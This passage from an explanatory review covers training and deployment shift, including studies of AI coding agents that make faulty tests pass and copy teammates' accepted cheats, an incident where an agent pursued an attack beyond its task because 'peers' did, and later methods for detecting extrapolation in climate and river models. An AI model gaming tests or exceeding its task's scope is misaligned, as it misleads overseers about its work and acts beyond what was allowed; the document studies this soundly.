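Baines and colleagues also tested rules that midtraining described but the later examples never demonstrated, including two of the charter's seven clauses. Charter midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses from 19% to 53%. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team removed demonstrations of the clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, the later examples made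 the models follow the undemonstrated rules less often.

The effect of charter midtraining also depended on the final stage of training. In another Gemma model, the midtraining increased charter-following by 34% when the team finished with worked examples, but by only 8% when they finished with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without letting the model reason first.

These settings are simple, and in most cases the team trained only one model per condition. AI companies may also have better midtraining methods. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that including a small share of data rewarding beneficial traits in reinforcement learning improved a model's behaviour well beyond that data. This is compatible with the trading experiments, in which the later stage of training had more influence, because OpenAI rewarded the traits directly in that later stage.

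In all these tests, the researchers changed the conditions, but a system in use can also change them itself, for instance when people or other AI systems respond to it in ways that make two of its motives conflict for the first time.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. When they work in teams, each agent's output becomes part of what the others read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how this affects behaviour in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents' weights were fixed, so any change in their behaviour came from what they read.

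Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might require 7 for an input whose right answer was 6, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned 7 for that one input.

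In most of the experiments, Vaid planted a record of teammates' earlier submissions and changed one feature of it at a time. Some agents could therefore see a cheat in the record while others, with the same model, problems and instructions, could not. The table shows how many agents cheated, depending on how many cheats labelled as accepted were in the record.

| OpenAI model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
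|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models probably depends on the task.

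The first column needs explaining because gpt-5.6-luna cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone under the basic instructions. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence added to the teams' instructions, which said that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. Agents in the first round had not yet seen any teammate's work, so the 33% cheating rate there, which Vaid describes as emerging spontaneously in teams, was mostly a response to the instructions.

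Even rare cheating can start the process in a large team. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 25% in a team of 4 (1 − 0.93⁴) and 69% in a team of 16 (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If an automatic check then accepts the cheat and shows it to everyone, most of the other agents may copy it in the next round.

Vaid tested two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The second is that the record shows agents a working method, which would explain why so much copying remained. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated too. Both explanations are probably right, and a team that leaves rejected cheats visible would still be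 showing agents how to cheat.

An honest teammate's warning helped most if it came before the cheat was accepted. Among agents that read a warning in the team chat, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted.

The habit carried over only partly to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The influence lasted mainly within one conversation, and the experiments do not show a lasting change in the model.

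Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others.

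This last comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because the later cheaters were not assigned at random. Part of the 30% may also be a reaction to honest failures. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and nobody cheat, while none cheated with an empty record. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one planted cheater does not always start a spread.

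All the tasks were programming problems with one wrong test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The study is still the best measurement of endogenous shift discussed here, because Vaid observed the same models with and without the changed surroundings rather than assuming how they would react. It also shows that such a shift can develop without retraining and within a few rounds of work.

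### Evidence from systems in use

Other agents may have had a similar influence in a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The wording closely fits Vaid's findings, but the other agents' influence is an inference, because nobody could observe the same agent without its peers and, as Vaid points out, a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

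Großmann also argues that widespread use of AI could change the values by which people judge it, for example by making them more comfortable with AI systems that act on their own. Krueger and colleagues had raised a related possibility, that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences. Neither argument is backed by measurements, which would be hard to make because people's values also change for many other reasons.

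Medical examples in the literature often illustrate how a prediction can change the outcome without measuring the effect. Fybish and Susnjak use two throughout their review. In one, a hospital model predicts that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The second model would look accurate in the hospital's records even if the patient could have survived, so good accuracy after release doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

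Krueger and colleagues cite a case from real hospital data, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015. Patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A model fitted to such records would rate them as low-risk, and doctors who relied on it might give them less care, removing the reason their risk was low. The lower risk was present in the data, but the harm is a prediction of what would have happened if doctors had used the model.

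Records collected after a model's release are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a hospital model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of returning, staff respond with extra care, and 20% return. The care may have prevented a third of the returns, or the model's estimate may have been too high. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty in US school districts that predict which students are at risk of not graduating and then help them. Fybish and Susnjak note a further problem in lending, where a bank's later data may cover only the loans it approved, so the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

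A randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations. The hospital would calculate a risk for every patient but show it to staff for only half of them, chosen at random. If 30% of high-risk patients return when the risk is hidden and 20% return when it is shown, showing the prediction prevented 10 returns per 100 high-risk patients. If 20% return in both groups, showing the prediction had no effect and the model overestimated the risk.

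A trial must be large to detect a small effect. The hospital needs about 290 high-risk patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 33,000 in each half for a drop from 30% to 29%. A small trial that finds no difference can't rule out a small effect that would matter across a whole country.

Randomising individual patients also misses any influence that spreads between the two groups. If doctors learn from the predictions they see and treat all their patients differently, care also changes for the half whose predictions are hidden, and the measured effect is too small. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole hospitals at random, or by introducing the model in some hospitals earlier than in others. The same problem arose in Vaid's networks, because one agent's cheating could affect agents several links away.

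Few studies compare what happens around a deployed AI system with what would happen in the same setting without it. This comparison becomes harder as use spreads. Researchers can introduce a model in ten hospitals and compare them with ten that don't have it yet, but once more than a billion people use AI systems and read text written with them, no comparable population remains unaffected. For systems used that widely, researchers would have to set up the comparison before release.

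## Detecting extrapolation before the errors are known

Engineers who size a reservoir for 2060 can't wait until then to learn whether their river model failed. They have the historical record, the projected weather and the model's predictions. Several methods use these to judge whether the predictions are still reliable, but all of them have the same limit.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a river model predicts that 40% of each month's rain runs off, as it did in the record. The table gives values in millimetres for three later months in two possible worlds. In world B, a long drought has lowered the groundwater, much as the Millennium Drought did in parts of Australia.

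| Rain | Predicted runoff | Runoff in world A | Runoff in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| 80 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The model's predictions are perfect in world A and 60% too high in world B. A detector that receives only the rain and the predictions gets the same numbers in both worlds, so it raises an alarm in both or in neither. Making the detector random doesn't help, because if it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in world A, it also has only a 5% chance of detecting the failure in world B.

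Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general limit for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Even someone who knew exactly the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs could not calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption that determines the new P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

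One sufficient assumption is covariate shift, provided the old data cover all the new inputs. Another is label shift, in which the outcomes change their frequency but each outcome still produces the same mix of inputs. The two assumptions can lead to different error estimates for the same data. Suppose a clinic's program labels every patient with a fever as ill. Of 100 past patients, 20 were ill. Sixteen of the ill patients and 8 of the 80 healthy ones had a fever, so the program made 12 mistakes. Among 100 new patients, 66 have a fever. Under covariate shift, a third of the patients with a fever are healthy, as before, and about 5% of the others are ill, which gives about 24 mistakes. Under label shift, 80 of the new patients are ill, and the program makes 18 mistakes. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can be right in both situations.

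It is unclear which assumption suits a changing climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat climate change as covariate shift, while Agana Navarro and colleagues, whose emulators take emissions as input, argue that it also changes P(Y|X). Most of the methods that follow require P(Y|X) to stay at least approximately the same.

### Distance from the training data

In *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart* (2020), Watson-Parris advised climate modellers to choose training simulations that span all possible outcomes, and suggested automatically detecting inputs that fall outside them. A simple detector measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training case.

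Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a detector for environmental maps, which scientists often produce by training a model on scattered field samples and applying it to a whole continent. They standardise each input, multiply it by its importance in the trained model, and find the distance d from the new place to the nearest training sample. Dividing by the average distance between training samples gives the dissimilarity index:

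DI = d / (average distance between training samples)

Suppose a new place differs from its nearest sample by 0.5 standard deviations in an input with importance 3 and by 2 standard deviations in an input with importance 1. The weighted differences are 1.5 and 2, so d is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If the average distance is 5, the index is 0.5. If the two differences were swapped, the index would be about 1.2.

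The area of applicability consists of all places whose index is below a threshold. To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation, in which modellers repeatedly hold out one part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out part. They calculate each training sample's index relative to samples outside its own part. Their 2020 version set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, the version they published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6.

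Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks for Europe, where they knew the right answer everywhere. For each task, they trained a random forest on between 25 and 100 samples. Inside the area of applicability, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Outside it, the true error was considerably larger. In one example, the width of the random forest's own prediction intervals stayed constant beyond the data, so the intervals could not have been used to detect the extrapolation.

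*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) similarly shows that cross-validated accuracy is closer to a map's true accuracy inside the area of applicability. But these simulations used the same relation between inputs and outcome everywhere, so they could not show what happens under concept shift. A review, *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), recommends using the method to complement an independent test.

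The index can also be low in a region with hardly any training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) points out that one isolated training sample is enough to give nearby inputs a low index, and adds a count of the training samples within the threshold distance.

The importance weights come from the model under test, so they can reflect its mistakes. If a river model has wrongly learned to ignore evaporative demand, that input gets little weight, and an unprecedented value barely raises the index. A detector that weights all inputs equally avoids this problem but raises many alarms about irrelevant inputs.

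Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried distance-based detection inside a running climate model. A network corrected the errors of a coarse physics-based model, and a detector switched off the correction for any column of air that looked unfamiliar. They compared two kinds of detector. The min–max detector accepts a column if every value lies within its training range. The other, a one-class support vector machine, adds up the column's similarity to selected training columns:

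score = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ · distance²)

Here αᵢ is the weight of training column i, and γ determines how quickly similarity falls as columns differ more. With the temperatures at 79 heights as inputs and the γ that Sanford and colleagues used, a column that differs from a training column by half a standard deviation at every height has a similarity of 0.37 to it. At a full standard deviation, the similarity is 0.02. The detector rejects any column that scores lower than every training column.

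| Run | Columns without correction | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model alone | 100% | 2.09 °C | 1.78 mm/day |
| Correction, no detector | 0% | 2.43 °C | 3.39 mm/day |
| Correction, min–max detector | 36% | 5.15 °C | 3.57 mm/day |
| Correction, similarity of temperature | 40% | 1.58 °C | 1.40 mm/day |
| Correction, similarity of temperature and humidity | 51% | 1.53 °C | 1.24 mm/day |

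The run without a detector crashed after 38 days, so its errors cover a shorter period than those of the other runs. The min–max detector prevented the crash, but the simulated climate still became much worse. This is strong evidence that checking inputs one at a time is not enough. The similarity detectors gave the best results, even though the better of them rejected half of all columns.

These runs lasted one year and did not simulate a warmer climate. The unfamiliar columns arose because the correction changed the air that the network received next. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can break a harmful feedback loop when a conventional model is available as a fallback. It did not test how often the detector would be right in the climate of 2060, or how much of the correction it would leave in place.

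### Disagreement between models

Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause larger errors, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that alarms about harmless shifts lead to needless retraining. Differences between models' predictions might be a more direct sign of error. Developers train several copies of a model from different random starting weights, hoping their predictions will match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

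Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested this on rivers. They trained ten LSTMs on data from 1980–2005 for 269 catchments in western Canada and compared the spread of the ten predictions with the actual errors in 2013–2022. Their measure for M models is

factor = standard deviation of the errors / (spread · √((M + 1)/M))

A factor of 1 means the spread is the right size. If the ten predictions typically differ by 1 millimetre a day and the errors have a standard deviation of 4.2 millimetres a day, the factor is 4.2/1.05 = 4.

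The factor was 2.1 on days with the lowest predicted flows and 4.3 on days with the highest. When Gallant and Wilson sorted days by observed flow instead, it rose to 10 for flows above the 99th percentile of the training period and to 18 for flows above that period's maximum. The ensemble was therefore most overconfident about the largest floods, which matter most.

The figure of 18 probably overstates how weak the spread is. Choosing days by their observed flow favours days when the river rose more than the models could have predicted, and tests on record-breaking weather have the same bias. Gauges are also less accurate in extreme floods, and only 603 of the daily flows were above the old maximum. The rise from 2.1 to 4.3 is better evidence because it comes from sorting days by predicted flow, which forecasters can do before the flood arrives.

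The ensemble's spread was a good guide to which days had larger errors. But predicted flow alone was nearly as good, so the ensemble added little to the common knowledge that high flows are harder to predict. Gallant and Wilson conclude that multiplying the spread by a constant would not correct it, because the errors grew faster than the spread.

The spread among ensemble members does not reveal errors that they all share. All ten LSTMs received the same weather data, so if those data missed half of a storm, all ten would underestimate the flood. They also had the same design, and the predictions of networks with this design tend to level off in extreme rain.

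The evaporation example shows that the models in an ensemble can all give nearly the same wrong answer. Suppose many copies of the model start with random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent brings the sum of the two weights to 1 but leaves their difference unchanged, so the learned effect of warming averages 0.5 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The true effect is zero, so the average error is about seven times the spread. The spread is small because training from similar starting points finds only a narrow group of the weights that fit the record.

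Some newer methods therefore look for models whose predictions differ as much as possible. In the evaporation example, such a search could find the pairs (2, −1) and (0, 1), which fit the old data equally well but make opposite predictions about warming. This would show that the old data can't determine which prediction is right.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor called D3M that uses disagreement between predictions as a warning sign. They train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. They then repeatedly draw batches of familiar cases, sample many alternative sets of predictions for each batch, and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the main model. For example, if three sets disagree with the main model on 4, 6 and 9 of 50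 cases, the largest disagreement is 18%. After release, they measure the largest disagreement on a batch of new inputs in the same way and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The next table shows how often four methods detected shifts that had reduced accuracy, using 50 new cases and allowing false alarms about 10% of the time.

| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | Recollected everyday photos | Tissue images from other hospitals |
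|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (a form of Mahalanobis distance) | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

For the photos, the distance method raised alarms less often than the permitted false-alarm rate, so it had no value there. Detectron, which trains new models to disagree on the new cases, did better than D3M in two of the three tests. But it needs the original training data and further training during use, which hospitals may not be able to provide. D3M needs neither, though its detection rate for heart patients varied greatly between repetitions.

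Nguyen and colleagues also tested a shift that hardly reduced a model's accuracy. They trained the model on data from before 2018 to predict hospital deaths, then applied it to data from later half-years. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other methods did so more often.

Given the impossibility result, D3M's theoretical guarantees must rely on assumptions about the shift and the true relation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only the last layer produces models with too little variety, so D3M may miss models that would disagree more strongly. They did not test D3M on climate or river models, which usually predict amounts instead of categories.

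### Models that estimate their own errors

Another approach is to train a network to predict the size of its own errors. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, did this by adding a second set of outputs to a network that calculates the effects of deep clouds. They trained the network on simulations from one climate model and ran it inside another, called ICON, alongside a conventional formula.

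To set the network's share λ, they find the percentile rank q of its predicted error among the predicted errors on familiar data:

λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀), limited to values from 0 to 1

With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, the mixture uses only the network if q is below 10 and only the conventional formula if q is above 60. At q = 35 it gives them equal weight. In one-year runs, the typical error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.491 millimetres a day with the conventional formula, 0.600 with the network alone and 0.387 with the mixture.

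The mixture had smaller rainfall errors than either scheme alone, but the comparison was somewhat biased in its favour. Heuer and colleagues chose these values of p₀ and p₁ because they gave the lowest error on this measure, and the network that ran alone had been trained without the penalty for breaking conservation laws.

One result raises doubts about the error estimates themselves. On familiar data, the average of λ would be 0.35, since q is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Inside ICON, the average was about 0.67. Heuer and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign of a considerable shift in the inputs, yet the network's predicted errors were smaller in ICON than on familiar data. Conditions in ICON may have been easier to predict, or the error estimates may have extrapolated badly. ICON has no detailed cloud simulation to check the estimates against.

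Heuer and colleagues expect λ to fall in a changed climate, which would make the model rely more on the conventional formula. That would be the right response, but they did not simulate future warming to check whether this happens. They also suggest that a separate detector like the one Sanford and colleagues built might be more reliable far from the training data.

Garg and colleagues use confidence to estimate the accuracy of a whole set of predictions. Their method, average thresholded confidence, first finds a confidence level t such that the share of familiar cases below t equals the known error rate. It then assumes that the same level works for new cases:

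estimated error = share of new cases with confidence below t

Suppose that, on familiar cases, a classifier is wrong 15% of the time and its confidence is below 0.7 also 15% of the time. If its confidence is below 0.7 in 28% of new cases, its estimated error rate on the new cases is 28%. The cases below 0.7 need not be the ones it gets wrong. The table shows how far accuracy estimates made this way were from the true accuracy of image classifiers, in percentage points.

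| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos, familiar kinds of object | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

A new subtype might be a species of bird that the network never saw in training but still has to label "bird". Garg and colleagues' method was the best of those they tested, but an error of 18 points could make a poor classifier look acceptable. The estimates got worse in the cases that required extrapolation.

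A language model can signal uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model gets wrong instead of leaving unanswered. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 60%, it gives 240 wrong answers and leaves 160 questions unanswered. A model that answers 900 correctly at the same rate gives only 60 wrong answers. A low rate would mean that, on questions of this kind, a model usually gives no answer instead of a wrong one. But the test covers factual questions, so even a low rate wouldn't show whether the model would detect that a plan suited to last year's conditions no longer works.

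### Prediction intervals under shift

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval that should contain the outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer sets aside K calibration cases that the model didn't train on and sorts the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure rate ε, the half-width of the interval is the error at rank

(K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

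With 99 cases and ε = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100, and so a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, however inaccurate, but a less accurate model gets wider intervals.

The formula also shows why rare floods are difficult. With only 99 calibration cases, a 99.9% interval needs the case ranked 100th, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) adapts the method to such events and applies it to forecasts of the Aare river at Bern.

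A changing climate breaks exchangeability. Suppose the calibration data contain 90 ordinary days with errors of at most 2 millimetres and 9 hot days with larger errors. The 90% interval then has a half-width of at most 2 millimetres, so it contains the true value on every ordinary day but on none of the hot days. If half of all days are hot in 2060, the interval will contain the true value only about 50% of the time.

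If only the frequency of hot days has changed, the developer can correct the interval. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes how to weight each calibration error by P_deploy(X) / P_train(X), the same ratio that turns the training error into the deployment error. In the example, the hot days then carry half the total weight, so the interval must cover at least eight of the nine hot-day errors. As before, the ratio is undefined for kinds of day missing from the data, and the guarantee fails if hot days now produce larger errors than they used to.

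*SteelAgent* (2026), a study of models that predict the strength of steel, shows how badly the uncorrected method can fail. When the test data came from a source left out of training, the nominal 90% intervals contained only 37.6% of the measured strengths. Across the tests, the share of strengths inside the intervals ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, but the average interval width varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals, so a user would not have noticed the failure from the widths.

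When the nature of the change is unknown, developers can give recent errors more weight in setting prediction intervals. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that if the data drift slowly, these intervals contain the true value about as often as intended. The maximum shortfall depends on the weights and the size of the drift. For example, if the weighted drift is 0.05, a 90% interval still contains the true value at least 85% of the time. But nobody can calculate the drift between today and 2060 without data from 2060.

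Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, derived an upper bound on the gap between how often prediction sets are supposed to contain the true value and how often they do. The bound separates the effect of covariate shift from that of concept shift. In tests on six datasets, their method reduced the gap to as little as 3.2%, and its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method designed for the worst case.

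Intervals can also cause a shift when other people respond to the forecaster. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies a robot that predicts the paths of others nearby and keeps a safety margin around each prediction. If conformal prediction gives a wider margin, the robot drives differently, the others react, and the errors measured earlier no longer apply to their behaviour. Binny and Dixit therefore collect new data with each new margin and recalculate the margin until it stops changing.

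Suppose the robot needs a margin of 1 metre if it previously used none, and each metre of margin adds half a metre to the prediction errors. The margins in successive rounds are then 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres, and they approach 2. The margin settles if its sensitivity to the data, multiplied by the data's sensitivity to the margin, is below 1, which resembles the condition for retraining. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the repeated method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

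Binny and Dixit assume that a small change in the data changes the margin only slightly, but this can fail. Suppose 90% of the errors are 1 metre and 10% are 5 metres, so a margin of 1 metre covers 90% of cases. If one more case in a hundred has an error of 5 metres, the margin must rise to 5 metres to cover 90%. The method also offers no guarantee until the behaviour of the others has settled.

### Outcomes that arrive late

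Once some outcomes are known, a monitor can detect concept shift. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking the share of recent outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If 90% intervals contain only 19 of the last 50 outcomes, something has changed, though the count can't show what. The study did not establish how often this check would raise false alarms.

A monitor that checks after every outcome has many chances to raise a false alarm. One solution is like making a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each outcome, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the error is in the upper half of past errors and by 0.5 if it is in the lower half. If nothing has changed, the two results are equally likely and the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs.

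Suppose the relation changes so that 80% of errors fall in the upper half. After 20 outcomes, typically 16 errors will have fallen there, and the stake will be 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41. The stake usually passes 20 after about 16 outcomes. *WATCH* (2025) adds weights to tests of this kind so that developers can test other claims, such as the claim that the inputs have changed but the relation hasn't.

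Collecting 16 outcomes takes about two weeks for a daily forecast but 16 years for yearly runoff, which is longer than the whole Millennium Drought. Monthly data would be faster, but a dry month often follows another dry month, so the errors are not independent and the 5% limit no longer holds. A stronger bet could shorten the wait if the monitor's designers guessed correctly what the change would look like. The outcome of a single projection for 2060 comes too late to help.

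Acting on forecasts can make the outcomes themselves misleading. Suppose a service issues 100 flood warnings, and 80 of the floods would occur if nobody responded. Reservoir operators release water in time and prevent 60 of them. The log then shows 20 floods after 100 warnings:

success rate in the log = (80 − 60) / 100 = 20%

A monitor that uses this log will flag a model whose warnings were right 80% of the time. If the developers respond by making the model less sensitive, operators will get fewer warnings and more floods will reach the town.

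The log can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model gets worse, and only 50 of 100 warned floods would occur without a response. The operators have lost trust in the model, so they prevent only 10 of them. The log shows 40 floods, and the success rate seems to have doubled, although the model's true success rate fell from 80% to 50%. Conformal intervals calibrated on this log would also be wrong.

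For floods, a fairly simple remedy is to compare the forecast with the flow into the reservoir instead of the flow at the town, since the operators' releases don't change the inflow. Floods that arrived without a warning also remain valid evidence, because nobody acted to prevent them. A hospital has no equivalent measurement for a patient who received extra care, so it needs a comparison group.

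### Physical checks and substitutes for them

A modeller can check today whether a prediction for 2060 obeys a conservation law, because the law holds in every climate and the check needs no observed outcome. A high accuracy score does not replace this check. The river model built by Li and colleagues did not conserve water, yet it had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.93.

Heuer and colleagues used such a check on their cloud component. Deep clouds warm the air by condensing water vapour, so the heat a column of air gains has to match the heat that condensation releases. Rain of 10 millimetres a day releases about 289 watts per square metre. If a network predicts this rain but warms the column by 339 watts per square metre, the extra 50 has no source. Their network without the conservation penalty had imbalances of up to this size in its average predictions, while the mixture nearly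 conserved energy. Anyone could calculate this imbalance in a simulation of 2060 without knowing the true weather.

Testing a model against a different known climate can also reveal problems that ordinary scores miss. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) compared an ocean emulator with a physics-based simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. The emulator reproduced large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but did not reproduce interactions deep in the ocean as well. Versions from later in training with a lower mean squared error did not always do better on this test.

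A conservation law rules out physically impossible predictions, but many possible ones are also wrong. In the example with two worlds, 100 millimetres of rain can produce either 40 or 25 millimetres of runoff without breaking the water balance, since the rest can evaporate or soak in. Some models also don't report the quantities a check needs, which is why Li and colleagues could not score 49% of their 1,184 combinations of model and test.

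Tests that change one input reveal faults that conservation checks miss. A model that ignores temperature can conserve water in every run, and only comparing a cooler run with a warmer one will reveal the fault. This kind of test also works where no conservation law exists. Li and colleagues cite CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language models. Its users write pairs of inputs and specify whether the output must stay the same or move in a certain direction.

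Changing an applicant's name should not change the risk a lending model predicts, and adding a missed payment should not lower it. Users can also check whether predictions are logically consistent. If an AI system gives a 60% probability that a law will pass by June and a 50% probability that it will pass by December, at least one answer is wrong, and a user can tell before either date.

Such rules are weaker than physical laws because they come from the tester's judgement, which may be mistaken or become outdated. A system can also satisfy them while being consistently wrong. But they can reveal a change that interviews miss, like the one in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues. The fairness charter in that experiment doesn't allow price to affect the choice of crew, so a tester could change only the prices and check whether the model's choice changed.
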